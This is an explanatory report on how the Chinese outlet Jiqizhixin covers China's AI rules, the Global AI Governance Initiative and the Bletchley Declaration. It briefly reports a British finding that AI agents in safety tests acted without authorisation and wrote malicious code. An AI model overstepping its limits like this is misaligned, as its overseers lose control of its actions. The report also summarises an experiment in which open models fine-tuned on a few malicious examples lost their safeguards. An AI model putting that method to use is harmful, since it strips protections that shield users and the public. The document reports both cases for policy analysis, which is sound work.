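# How Jiqizhixin reports Chinese AI regulation and international AI safety talks

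## What Jiqizhixin is and what counts as its coverage

Jiqizhixin (机器之心, "mind of the machine") is a Chinese online news outlet that covers artificial intelligence for researchers, engineers and investors. It publishes in English under the name Synced. Since 2022 the Chinese government has introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and, with the Interim Measures of August 2023, generative AI. Chinese officials and scientists have also joined international talks on AI risk, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and the November 2023 summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. Jiqizhixin's readers include the engineers who have to work under the rules, so its coverage is a natural place to look for what they learn about the rules and the talks.

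Sources disagree about when Jiqizhixin was founded. The outlet's own profile, in Wizikey's media directory entry *Synced*, gives March 2014. *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, a survey of Chinese technology media by the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives 2015. The outlet's own date is probably the better one, though its profile is partly promotional and also calls it China's "most influential" media leader.

A Beijing company, Jiqi Zhixin Technology, operates Jiqizhixin. According to Marbridge Consulting's *AI and Tech News Platform 'Synced' Completes RMB 7-digit Funding* (2017), 4Paradigm, a firm that sells machine learning to banks and telecoms companies, reportedly took an equity stake in August 2017 for between one and ten million yuan. Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, had led an earlier round that February. Marbridge doesn't give the size of the stakes, and the ownership may well have changed since.

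The company earns money from the industry it reports on. In 2017 it offered investment matching, recruitment and help with international partnerships, and in 2018 Synced organised a conference in Stockholm for Tencent. ByteDance and Tencent both run services that fall under China's AI rules. This is a reason to check who wrote each item about those rules, though it doesn't prove that the coverage is slanted.

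Jiqizhixin publishes on two websites, jiqizhixin.com in Chinese and syncedreview.com in English, and through an official account on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Anyone can open an official account, and its articles go to subscribers' feeds, much like a newsletter. In spring 2016 the outlet counted over 140,000 WeChat subscribers and 22,000 visits a day, plus 30,000 daily page views on other platforms such as Baidu and Toutiao. The same article can therefore appear in several places, and a copy posted by the outlet's own account on another platform counts the same as the original.

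Jiqizhixin mostly covers technical subjects. ChinaTalk says it follows machine learning research much more closely than generalist technology outlets do and hosts a directory of AI models. The two sample articles in ChinaTalk's guide are about Chinese models arriving on Amazon's cloud service and the launch of a research agent from Alibaba's Tongyi team. The guide describes its rival AI Era (新智元) as a blend of repackaged Western stories and accessible explainers, and credits 36Kr, a business outlet, with some of the best original reporting on technology companies. Jiqizhixin's English site does cover government, at least as business news. One index page lists Synced's *Shanghai's 2025 Ambition to Be the New Energy and Self-Driving Vehicles Hub*, a short item on a city government plan, alongside items on a chip shortage, a stock market listing and a robotics funding round.

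### How many people it reaches

The best recent evidence on readership comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The fellow collected 61 mainland Chinese items about four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for an American AI "Manhattan Project". *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, is about states deterring one another from building superintelligence. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells the story of a race between the US and China. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes the main dangers of powerful AI and possible defences.

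The last two essays each drew over 20 Chinese items, compared with 13 for Aschenbrenner and six for Hendrycks. Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more than 100,000. From this the fellow estimated that the two most covered essays probably had over a million readers each, and the others hundreds of thousands each. About 85% of the items took no position on the essay they described.

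The fellow judged AI-focused WeChat accounts to be the highest-quality sources, "particularly" AI Era and Synced (Jiqizhixin's English name), each with millions of followers and regular syndication on mainstream sites. If the 2016 figure of 140,000 was right, Jiqizhixin's audience has grown more than tenfold in a decade. The fellow gives no scoring to support the quality judgement, and the commentary doesn't break down views by outlet. The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views. The study is decent evidence that Jiqizhixin has a very large audience and handles foreign safety writing competently, but it doesn't show how many people read any one Jiqizhixin article.

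It also doesn't measure coverage of Chinese policy, and its findings would be a poor guide to that coverage. Only 43% of the items mentioned competition between the US and China, although it is central to all four essays. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The fellow thinks such cuts are mostly the choices of individual editors and contributors, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some items did discuss the China passages. None of the examples of cuts comes from Jiqizhixin. A cautious editor removes politically awkward passages about China from a foreign essay, but would presumably print a Chinese regulation in full. A figure for omissions from foreign essays therefore can't be applied to coverage of Chinese regulations.

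Only Jiqizhixin's own policy articles could settle the question, and very little of its archive is accessible. Searches for its articles on the Chinese AI rules, the Bletchley Declaration and IDAIS found none. The only article that opened on its Chinese site (机器之心) is a podcast transcript from 2018. The other accessible material was a few index pages from its English site and scattered copies on other platforms. These results are weak evidence about what Jiqizhixin published, because search engines outside WeChat index WeChat posts poorly.

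### Five kinds of item

An article on Jiqizhixin's account may contain statements by a regulator, a foreign journalist, a conference host, a university laboratory or the outlet's own staff. These are not all Jiqizhixin's own statements, so it helps to sort them by who wrote them.

A **reprinted official text** is the easiest to recognise because it has numbered articles, an issuing body and a date. Readers can also compare it with the government's version. For the Interim Measures, that version is *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室), which regulates online content and data. The order bears the names of the heads of seven government bodies and is dated 10 July 2023. Reprints from the state news agency Xinhua can likewise be recognised by the source line and reporters' names at the top.

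**Translated foreign news** carries a credit. A programming tutorial on the outlet's NetEase account, 机器之心's *情人节后先飙车*, opens with 选自 ("selected from") and the name of the original blog, followed by 机器之心编译. The word 编译 (*bianyi*) means translating and editing together, so the label allows for cuts. These can be large, as when 36Kr ran an abridged translation of an article on AI companions by Zilan Qian. By Qian's account in ChinaTalk, the translators dropped the comparison of American and Chinese regulation and the section on the Chinese government's motives, and turned "inside the Great Firewall" into "inside the Great Wall".

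Translation can also change meaning for reasons unrelated to politics. The 2018 transcript on Jiqizhixin's site is from an episode of *Eye on A.I.*, for which Jiqizhixin was the Chinese partner, and it prints the English and Chinese together. In the English, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, describes agents that can act in the world as well as passively observe it. In the Chinese, he says that people can design agents that act in the world but can, to some extent, only passively observe those agents. Clark's prediction that language will be one of the last things AI researchers master also becomes, in the Chinese, a claim that language will be the last ability unique to humans. These look like ordinary mistakes, probably made in haste, but someone reading only the Chinese would think Clark had said something rather alarming about human control.

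An **organisers' release** is text that a meeting's hosts supply, and it is harder to spot because outlets often run it without saying so. Safe AI Forum's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), an account of the third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice, is a labelled example. It appears as a news item on the website of a Tsinghua University institute, below a line giving the forum's WeChat account as the source. The forum co-hosted the meeting, and the institute's dean, Zhang Ya-Qin, took part. The signs of an unlabelled release are full titles for every participant, long extracts from the agreed statement, no comment from anyone outside the meeting, and sentences that appear word for word on other sites.

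**Contributed articles** come from the people whose work they describe. Jiqizhixin publishes them in a column called AIxiv. The column's standing note invites submissions and counts more than 2,000 items so far from university and company laboratories. The note survives in a copy on 17golang, a reposting site, which calls AIxiv a column of "this site" but keeps the submission addresses ending in jiqizhixin.com. A contributed article on an AI safety method may be sound, but it is the laboratory's account of its own work, which Jiqizhixin only accepted for publication.

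The last category is **the outlet's own reporting**, meaning items that contain something its staff found out. The index page for Synced's *Chinese AI Startup Brings Diabetes Prediction to Shanghai Hospital* has a clear example, in which Synced's reporters searched the national company register and found that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, had set up a company in Shanghai called Huimo Business Consulting. The same page has an item on a press conference at which Intel and ByteDance announced a joint laboratory, but it is ambiguous because the reporter could have attended or worked from the handout.

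Some items fit two categories, such as a regulation reprinted in full under the outlet's own headline. The Chinese site of the *Global Times* newspaper did a mild version of this with a draft rule on humanlike AI companions that 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025) released for public comment in December 2025. The CAC had titled its document a "notice" on soliciting public comments, and the site reworded this as a news headline stating that the CAC was soliciting them. Below the headline, the site gave the original title, labeled 原标题, and then the text of the draft.

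Such an item is best treated as having two sources. The outlet is responsible for the headline, the decision to run the document, and any introduction, highlighting or cuts, while the articles of the regulation come from the CAC. If a headline picked out one duty, such as labelling AI-generated images, that would be evidence of what the editors thought their readers cared about. The labelling clause in the text would not be, because every faithful reprint includes it. A faithful reprint is still useful to readers because summaries can contain mistakes. For example, Latham & Watkins' *中国人工智能监管新规* (2023), a law firm's client alert, dates the start of the algorithm rules to March 2023, a year late.

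### What the law lets a commercial site report

Chinese law gives outlets a further reason to reprint. The CAC's Provisions on the Administration of Internet News Information Services, issued in May 2017 and effective that June, require a permit from anyone who provides news to the public online, and they expressly include public accounts like those on WeChat. They define news as reports and commentary on politics, the economy, military affairs, diplomacy and other public affairs, and on breaking events in society. On any ordinary reading, that definition excludes an article about a new way to train neural networks, but it probably covers one about a CAC regulation or an international declaration.

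The permit can cover three activities: gathering and publishing news, reprinting it, and running a platform on which others publish it. Only news organisations, companies they control and bodies under the official propaganda departments can get permission for the first. A private company can apply only for the other two. If it reprints news, it must take it from central or provincial state media or other approved sources. It must also name the source, author and original title, and must not distort the title's meaning or the content. The 原标题 ("original title") line on the *Global Times* site fits this requirement. Anyone who publishes news without a permit can be ordered to stop and fined 10,000 to 30,000 yuan.

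Taken literally, the Provisions allow a commercial technology site to reprint Xinhua's report on a diplomatic summit, but not to send its own reporter or translate a foreign agency's dispatch. They seem to be applied more loosely in practice, since dozens of the items that AI Frontiers counted were commercial or personal posts about essays full of geopolitics, and they stayed online. The Provisions make it more likely that a private outlet's coverage of regulation and diplomacy will consist of reprints, but that doesn't mean any particular outlet's coverage does. No available source shows whether Jiqizhixin holds a permit.

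### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) causes trouble throughout this subject because it means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI specialists usually use "safety" for preventing harm an AI system might do through accident, misuse or loss of control, and "security" for protecting systems, data or states from attack. The headline of the Venice release calls "AI安全" a "global public good". The institute's English version, Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), translates the term as "AI safety", which is clearly right, because the scientists were worried about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Translating it as "AI security" would turn the headline into a call for countries to cooperate on guarding AI systems against hackers and thieves.

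Context usually shows whether *anquan* means safety or security, but the meaning can change within one article. The Xinhua commentary *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二* (魏, 周 and colleagues, 2026) says that AI must be *anquan* (safe), reliable and controllable, and a few paragraphs later that no country should put its own *anquan* (national security) above that of others.

Specialists don't always agree on the choice either. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek et al., 2025) lists China's main technical standard for generative AI as "basic security requirements", but it also includes a commentary on the standard with "service safety" in its title. Official English versions of Chinese government documents also sometimes differ from the Chinese in ways that matter, according to the list. AI安全 in a Jiqizhixin headline could refer to runaway AI or leaked data, and an English reader has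 to read the article to find out which.

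## China's rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI

China has mostly regulated AI one use at a time. Its first rule, on recommendation algorithms, took effect on 1 March 2022. A rule on deep synthesis (using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes) took effect on 10 January 2023, and the Interim Measures on generative AI on 15 August 2023. The CAC led the drafting of all three. Each later rule reuses parts of the one before, so an engineer launching a chatbot in late 2023 had to know all three.

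None of Jiqizhixin's articles on these rules were found, so their dates, headlines and framing are unknown, but copies may still exist outside WeChat. 机器之心's *AI开始「研究自己」* (2026), a September article about using AI to study AI, is on the outlet's Sina account with a link to the WeChat original. Policy articles could also have been posted there. To be useful to engineers, such an article would need to explain which services a rule covers, what they must file and when, and what had changed since the draft.

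### Recommendation algorithms

The first rule covers apps and websites in mainland China that use algorithms to decide what people see. Companies must "actively transmit positive energy", and their staff must be able to intervene in lists of top searches and hot topics. Users can switch recommendations off, delete the tags an app uses to profile them, and get an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their rights. Companies may not charge people unreasonably different prices based on their characteristics. If an algorithm sets workers' schedules, the company must protect their pay and rest. The fullest account of the rule's origins is *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

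The rule also created a filing system for algorithms. A provider whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must give the CAC the algorithm's name, type and use, along with a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch.

The CAC published the draft alone in August 2021. The industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator co-signed the final text that December. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, list the added signatories first among the changes. Sheehan thinks the market regulator was probably responsible for a new clause against monopolistic uses of algorithms.

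By Sheehan's account, the rule began with the Communist Party's unease about ByteDance's Toutiao, which left software to decide which stories to feature. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that decision. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao didn't need an editor-in-chief and shouldn't push values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal that month without naming the app, and in September 2017 its website ran attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

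Toutiao invested in Jiqizhixin after the first editorial and before the September series, so an early Jiqizhixin article on recommendation algorithms would have been about an investor's main product.

### Deep synthesis

The second rule started as a response to deepfakes. In February 2019 a clip from a 1994 television drama went viral after an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's. That August the face-swapping app Zao reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days. The CAC issued a rushed rule on online video and audio that November, then worked on a fuller one.

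The term "deep synthesis" seems to have come from industry. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report proposing it as a replacement for "deepfake", which the report argued was an unscientific and stigmatising word for AI-generated content. Sheehan found no earlier use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media. The CAC adopted the term in the January 2022 draft of the fuller rule, though how it got there is unclear. The change may partly have backfired on Tencent, because the new term covered far more than face swaps, including AI-written text.

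Under the final text, issued on 25 November 2022, providers must review prompts and outputs, by machine or by hand, and must not produce or spread fake news. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must remind users to get the consent of anyone whose face or voice they edit. All output must carry a digital watermark, and output that could mislead the public also needs a conspicuous label. The labelling requirement covers "smart dialogue" that imitates a person, which includes chatbots, although the text was issued five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

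The deep synthesis rule affected app developers within months. On 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures came into force, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services, according to the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The store told developers that their apps lacked the licences required in China, and referred them to the rule.

### Journalism's part in the first two rules

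The recommendation rule's clause protecting workers falls largely outside the CAC's usual concerns. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into food delivery riders working for Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98% of the market. It drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists and described riders running red lights and riding against traffic to meet delivery times set by algorithms. The article went viral, and state media joined the criticism. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" for delivery times, and the CAC's draft the next month included the clause on workers.

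Advisers who helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry over it had prompted the clause. Sheehan doesn't name them, but their account is good evidence because they were involved and the dates fit. The clause had some effect on the companies. An engineering manager at one platform said that changing the delivery algorithm became a top priority, and Meituan states in its filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. It is less clear whether riders' lives improved, and Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work is still gruelling.

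Nothing comparable links Jiqizhixin to any of the rules. Sheehan discusses *Renwu*, *Caijing*, the *People's Daily* and several other outlets, but never mentions Jiqizhixin. Almost every early state media article on deepfakes cited American research, and one expert advising the CAC on algorithms pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Jiqizhixin translates foreign AI research for Chinese specialists, so its most plausible role would be introducing them to such ideas. But a single regulation may involve over a hundred outside experts, and showing that any of them got an idea from Jiqizhixin would require an adviser's testimony or a citation in a drafting document.

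### What a public chatbot has to do

The Interim Measures did not replace the two earlier rules. A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public has to go through roughly these steps:

1. **Check whether the Measures apply.** They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Under Article 2, research and in-house use fall outside them.

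2. **Check Article 17.** The security assessment and algorithm filing are compulsory for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase is vague, but a chatbot that anyone can use will probably count.

3. **Carry out the security assessment.** The Measures set no pass mark. A draft technical standard of October 2023 did: by Sheehan's account, less than 4% of each training dataset could be objectionable, and over 90% of answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. It also limited how often a model could refuse to answer, so a company couldn't pass simply by having its chatbot avoid politics.

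4. **File the algorithm.** Guangzhou's official guide to filing lists four documents: a signed undertaking, a description of how the company manages algorithm safety, the self-assessment report and a summary for publication. The CAC's online form asks for more than it publishes, including the datasets used in training and whether they contain biometric or personal data.

5. **File the model.** The application goes through the provincial internet office to the CAC, which publishes a filing number if it accepts. A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model, for example through an API, only has to register the product.

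6. **Label the output and control its content.** Labelling follows the deep synthesis rule. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false and harmful. It also requires measures against discrimination in training data and model design, and respect for intellectual property.

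The word for filing, *bei'an* (备案), normally means putting something on record. Sheehan found that with generative AI the CAC began treating it more like licensing, accepting a filing only once officials were satisfied with the model. Published accounts reflect this ambiguity. China Daily (2023) reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu AI and others opened their models to the public on 31 August 2023 after receiving government "approvals", whereas Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) calls the process registration. An article that translated *bei'an* literally would make launching a chatbot sound much easier than it was.

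The market is large despite the registration process. Beijing had over 200 registered models by January 2026, which the city said was 30% of the national total. That implies nearly 700 nationwide, not counting products built on them.

### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published a draft of the generative AI rule on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final version came out on 13 July and was much milder. The table compares the two texts. The draft is available in English from Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Translation*, and Han Kun's marked-up comparison covers both versions clause by clause.

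| | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Serving the public; research and in-house use excluded |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
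| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
| Penalties where no other law sets them | Suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension; no fine |

The change on accuracy probably mattered most to engineers. Language models generate text by predicting what comes next, and they sometimes produce false statements that sound confident. No developer in 2023 could promise that a chatbot's output would always be true, so a literal reading of the draft would have put every chatbot in breach. The July wording requires effort, which a company can document. The retraining deadline had a similar problem, because training a model not to repeat one bad answer doesn't guarantee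 that it won't produce a close variant.

PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the power to terminate a service was also removed, leaving suspension as the harshest measure. This mattered more to large companies than the removal of the fine, since 100,000 yuan is trivial for Baidu or Tencent. Companies can still be penalized under the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws.

Lawyers and academics mostly described the new text as a relief. Another Han Kun note, *平衡与发展* (2023), says that excluding research greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development, and that excluding in-house use reassured companies that wanted the technology for their own staff. The law firm Zhong Lun called the final duties more restrained. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025), by a professor at Kobe University, describes a strongly controlling draft followed by an abrupt turn towards innovation.

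The CAC dropped the fines and deadlines from the July text, but in the same months it made the rules stricter in practice by turning the filing into something close to a licence. A company that read only the text would have expected an easier launch than it got, and an article that only reprinted the text would have given its readers the same false impression.

### Are these AI safety rules?

The security assessment and the main technical standard both have *anquan* in their names, so the rules can be taken for AI safety rules in the sense used by people worried about catastrophic risk. How well they fit that description is disputable.

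The argument that the rules mainly control information rests on their origins and their tests. Sheehan traces both early rules to the party's concern about what people see online, and Article 4 opens with provisions on socialist values and subversion. The 2023 draft standard sets pass marks for objectionable training data and for answers about ideology, politics, race, gender and other topics. None of the tests Sheehan describes measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could evade its operators' control. A later version of the standard names more than 30 risks. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, some are familiar from international practice, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, while others concern how to answer questions about China's political system and history.

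The opposing argument is that the government could adapt its existing system to test for dangerous capabilities. Officials can already delay a model's public release until it passes a set of tests, and they collect information about its training data. Adding the new tests would mean changing a technical standard, which is easier than building a new regulator. The government has changed the filing system's purpose before, from recording algorithms to screening chatbots.

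There are signs of movement in that direction, although they fall short of a test that a model can fail. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, set out five AI safety risks at a press conference. Sheehan believes the same bureau drafted the generative AI rule. The keywords on the news site 界面's report of the press conference, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), include "loss of control" (失控), "agents" and "permissions".

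Two weaknesses would remain even if the tests changed. The Interim Measures exclude in-house use, so a laboratory could run a dangerous model internally for as long as it liked without falling under them, and some of the worst scenarios involve such models. Enforcement is also doubtful. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the final national standard, comes with a note that fierce competition and rapid releases make it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are. For now the rules are best described as content regulation, with some consumer protection and a checkpoint that could later be used against severe risks.

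### Rules since 2025

Newer rules have moved somewhat beyond content. The first, which took effect on 1 September 2025, required AI-generated material to carry visible labels and identifying data hidden in the file. WeChat and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, added features to comply by the deadline, according to Inside Telecom's *China’s Bold Approach to Regulating Synthetic Media and AI Content*. WeChat's compliance also made the rule relevant to Jiqizhixin as a publisher, if it used AI-generated pictures. Compliance seems to have been patchy. In June 2026 the CAC opened a complaints channel for 14 kinds of AI problem, including inadequate labelling, according to *中央网信办开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区* (2026), a report in the state newspaper 光明日报.

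The December 2025 draft on humanlike companions addressed how conversations affect users. Providers would have to remind people that they were talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over if someone spoke explicitly of suicide. The CAC has since issued final rules. Measures on ethics review followed in April 2026. They matter because ethics review can cover research, which the Interim Measures do not. On 1 December 2026 Southcn, a Guangdong news site, carried a Xinhua report on new ethics guidance for developing intelligent robots.

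AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, fit the older rules badly. In an article for the newspaper *Time Weekly*, *当AI开始替你决策，犯错了谁担责？*, 谢 and 赵 (2026) report that Zhong Chun, a scholar at Jinan University, thinks governance should shift from managing content to managing behaviour. An agent can do harm by sending a message or making a purchase without permission, even if it produces no banned text.

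China still seems to have no general AI law. Sheehan described a debate about one in early 2024, but the government has kept adding specific rules and amending older ones. In July 2026 the CAC reopened consultation on a 94-article revision of its basic regulation on internet services. The revision adds a section on AI that covers labels, algorithms, platform workers and the response to larger AI safety risks. TMTPost's report (2026) is a useful comparison because TMTPost, like Jiqizhixin, is a technology outlet. It reprints a six-point official summary and credits the CAC at the end.

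*Time Weekly* shows that Chinese outlets can also do their own reporting on AI rules. In *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发！专访中国信通院何波*, 袁 and 赵 (2026) start from a British government finding that AI agents had acted without authorisation in safety tests, including by writing malicious code. To explore what this means for China, they interviewed He Bo, who directs internet law research at a think tank under the industry ministry. He said that the basic legal framework for AI was already in place and that the hard part was enforcing it, but conceded that there was no consensus on who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. Lawyers are discussing whether companies should have to prove that their systems weren't at fault. Courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou reached sharply different conclusions in two very similar copyright cases over AI-generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

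## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

In autumn 2023 China backed two international texts on AI within two weeks. It wrote the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, alone, and Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The second, the Bletchley Declaration, came from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to it, as did the EU. New Zealand joined a year later.

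Neither the Initiative nor the Declaration is binding. The Initiative opens its proposals with "we would like to suggest", and the strongest verb in the Declaration is "resolve". Unlike the Interim Measures, neither text requires engineers to file or label anything.

### What the two texts say

The comparison below uses the official English versions of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) and *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

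| | Initiative | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Disinformation, interference in other countries' affairs, misuse by terrorists and criminals, military use, privacy, bias | Bias, privacy and deceptive content; from the most advanced models, misuse and control problems, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
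| Testing | A testing and assessment system based on levels of risk | Safety testing and evaluations, with developers of the most powerful systems bearing a particularly strong responsibility |
| Who takes part | All countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, with more say for developing countries | A broad range of partners, a research network on frontier AI safety, and further summits |
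| United Nations | Supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI | Mentions only the UN's Sustainable Development Goals |

The Declaration and the Initiative differ most on how severe the risks of AI could be. The Declaration singles out "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the best ones in 2023, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not. One reason it gives for concern is that nobody fully understands what these models can do. The Initiative mentions "unpredictable risks" but doesn't say how severe they might be.

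The Initiative deals more with the behaviour of other states. It opposes "exclusive groups" that keep countries from developing AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. These phrases almost certainly refer to American controls on AI chip exports, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi's announcement. The wording was probably settled by then, since the first version of the controls was already a year old.

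The Initiative sounds stricter than the Declaration on human control, because it demands control while the Declaration only describes a risk. But the Initiative gives little detail on how a developer would keep control, beyond calling for AI that people can review, monitor and trace.

Two of the Initiative's aims are also in tension. It calls on countries to stop terrorists from misusing AI and to make AI technologies available on open-source terms. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can alter the model and the company can't take it back. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter issue from the weeks after the summit, describes an experiment by researchers in Shanghai and California. They trained several open models on just 100 malicious examples, using a single chip for one hour, and the models then produced harmful content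 while remaining useful for ordinary tasks. The Declaration avoids this tension because it doesn't mention open source.

The texts are closer on sovereignty than they appear in the table. The Declaration says twice that countries may take different approaches according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and the Initiative calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices". China could therefore sign the Declaration without changing any of its rules on chatbots.

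Translation accounts for some of the remaining gap. The English Initiative never uses the word "safety", but the Chinese text uses *anquan* throughout, which the translators rendered as "security" or "secure". A journalist working from the Chinese would also have had a text that was, in places, aimed more clearly at whoever was ahead in AI. The Chinese opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate public opinion, whereas the English opposes using AI technologies to do so. The Chinese also says that companies selling AI abroad should accept the jurisdiction of the buyer's country, while the English says only that they should obey its laws.

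### China at the summit

China's attendance was in doubt until it accepted the invitation the week before the summit. Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, criticised her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the delegation, which included foreign ministry officials. Wu spoke at the opening session and shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

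Much of Wu's speech came from the Initiative. By Concordia AI's account, it called for stronger management of technological risks, for AI to stay under human control and for developing countries to have more say. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), published in *TIME*, reports that Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about nations' rights as an allusion to the chip controls.

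Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also sent representatives. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, attended the event as well as reporting on it. The Chinese scientist whose attendance is best documented is Zeng Yi, who directs a centre on AI ethics and governance at the academy. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of China's best-known computer scientists, signed a scientists' statement on AI risk shortly before the summit, but this was separate from the summit itself.

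### How Chinese outlets told the story

Searches didn't turn up a Jiqizhixin article on the Initiative either, nor one on the Declaration under either common Chinese spelling of Bletchley (布莱切利 and 布莱奇利). It is therefore unknown whether the outlet led with China's signature or with the foreign technologists, or mentioned catastrophic risk. Two reports by other outlets, both on Huanqiu, the Chinese site of the *Global Times*, show how differently Chinese journalists could handle the same document.

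The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news outlet, wrote the first, *首个全球性AI声明* (2023), which Huanqiu republished on 2 November. The headline mentions that China signed, and the article opens with the agreement by 28 countries and the EU that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity. Xinhua's account of Wu's delegation follows. Foreign technologists mostly appear later, in a passage on the dispute between Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who wanted tighter regulation, and Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who thought fears of doom were doing harm. The last substantial quotation is from Elon Musk.

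The Paper's article is informative but overstates the Declaration. It says the Declaration addresses fears for human survival and draws special attention to models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The Declaration doesn't mention extinction or name any companies. Some of the overstatement may come from the British and American coverage that the article draws on.

The *Global Times*'s own report, *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* (2023), appeared about nine days later. In it, 崔瑾玥 and 陈子帅 ask whether the Declaration can prevent an AI "mutiny", but the answers they report are mostly about smaller dangers. The report translates the Declaration's "unintended issues of control" as 无意识控制, roughly "unconscious control". Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains this as hallucination, in which a model trained on flawed data produces convincing falsehoods. The Declaration's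 phrase refers to models that don't do what people intend, which is a much larger worry, but a reader of this report could easily conclude that 28 governments had met to discuss factual errors by chatbots.

Xinhua's version would have been the safest for a private outlet to reprint, given the rules on online news. In the passages The Paper quotes, Xinhua reports Wu's call for better control of technological risks and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries. Those passages don't mention catastrophe, Wu's defence of open models or his remark about every nation's right to AI. If Jiqizhixin ran only Xinhua's version, its readers would have learned more about China's position than about the declaration China had signed.

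### Concern or influence

Some observers attribute China's participation to its leaders' real fear of severe harm from AI. Others see it as an attempt to shape global rules, and perhaps to gain time.

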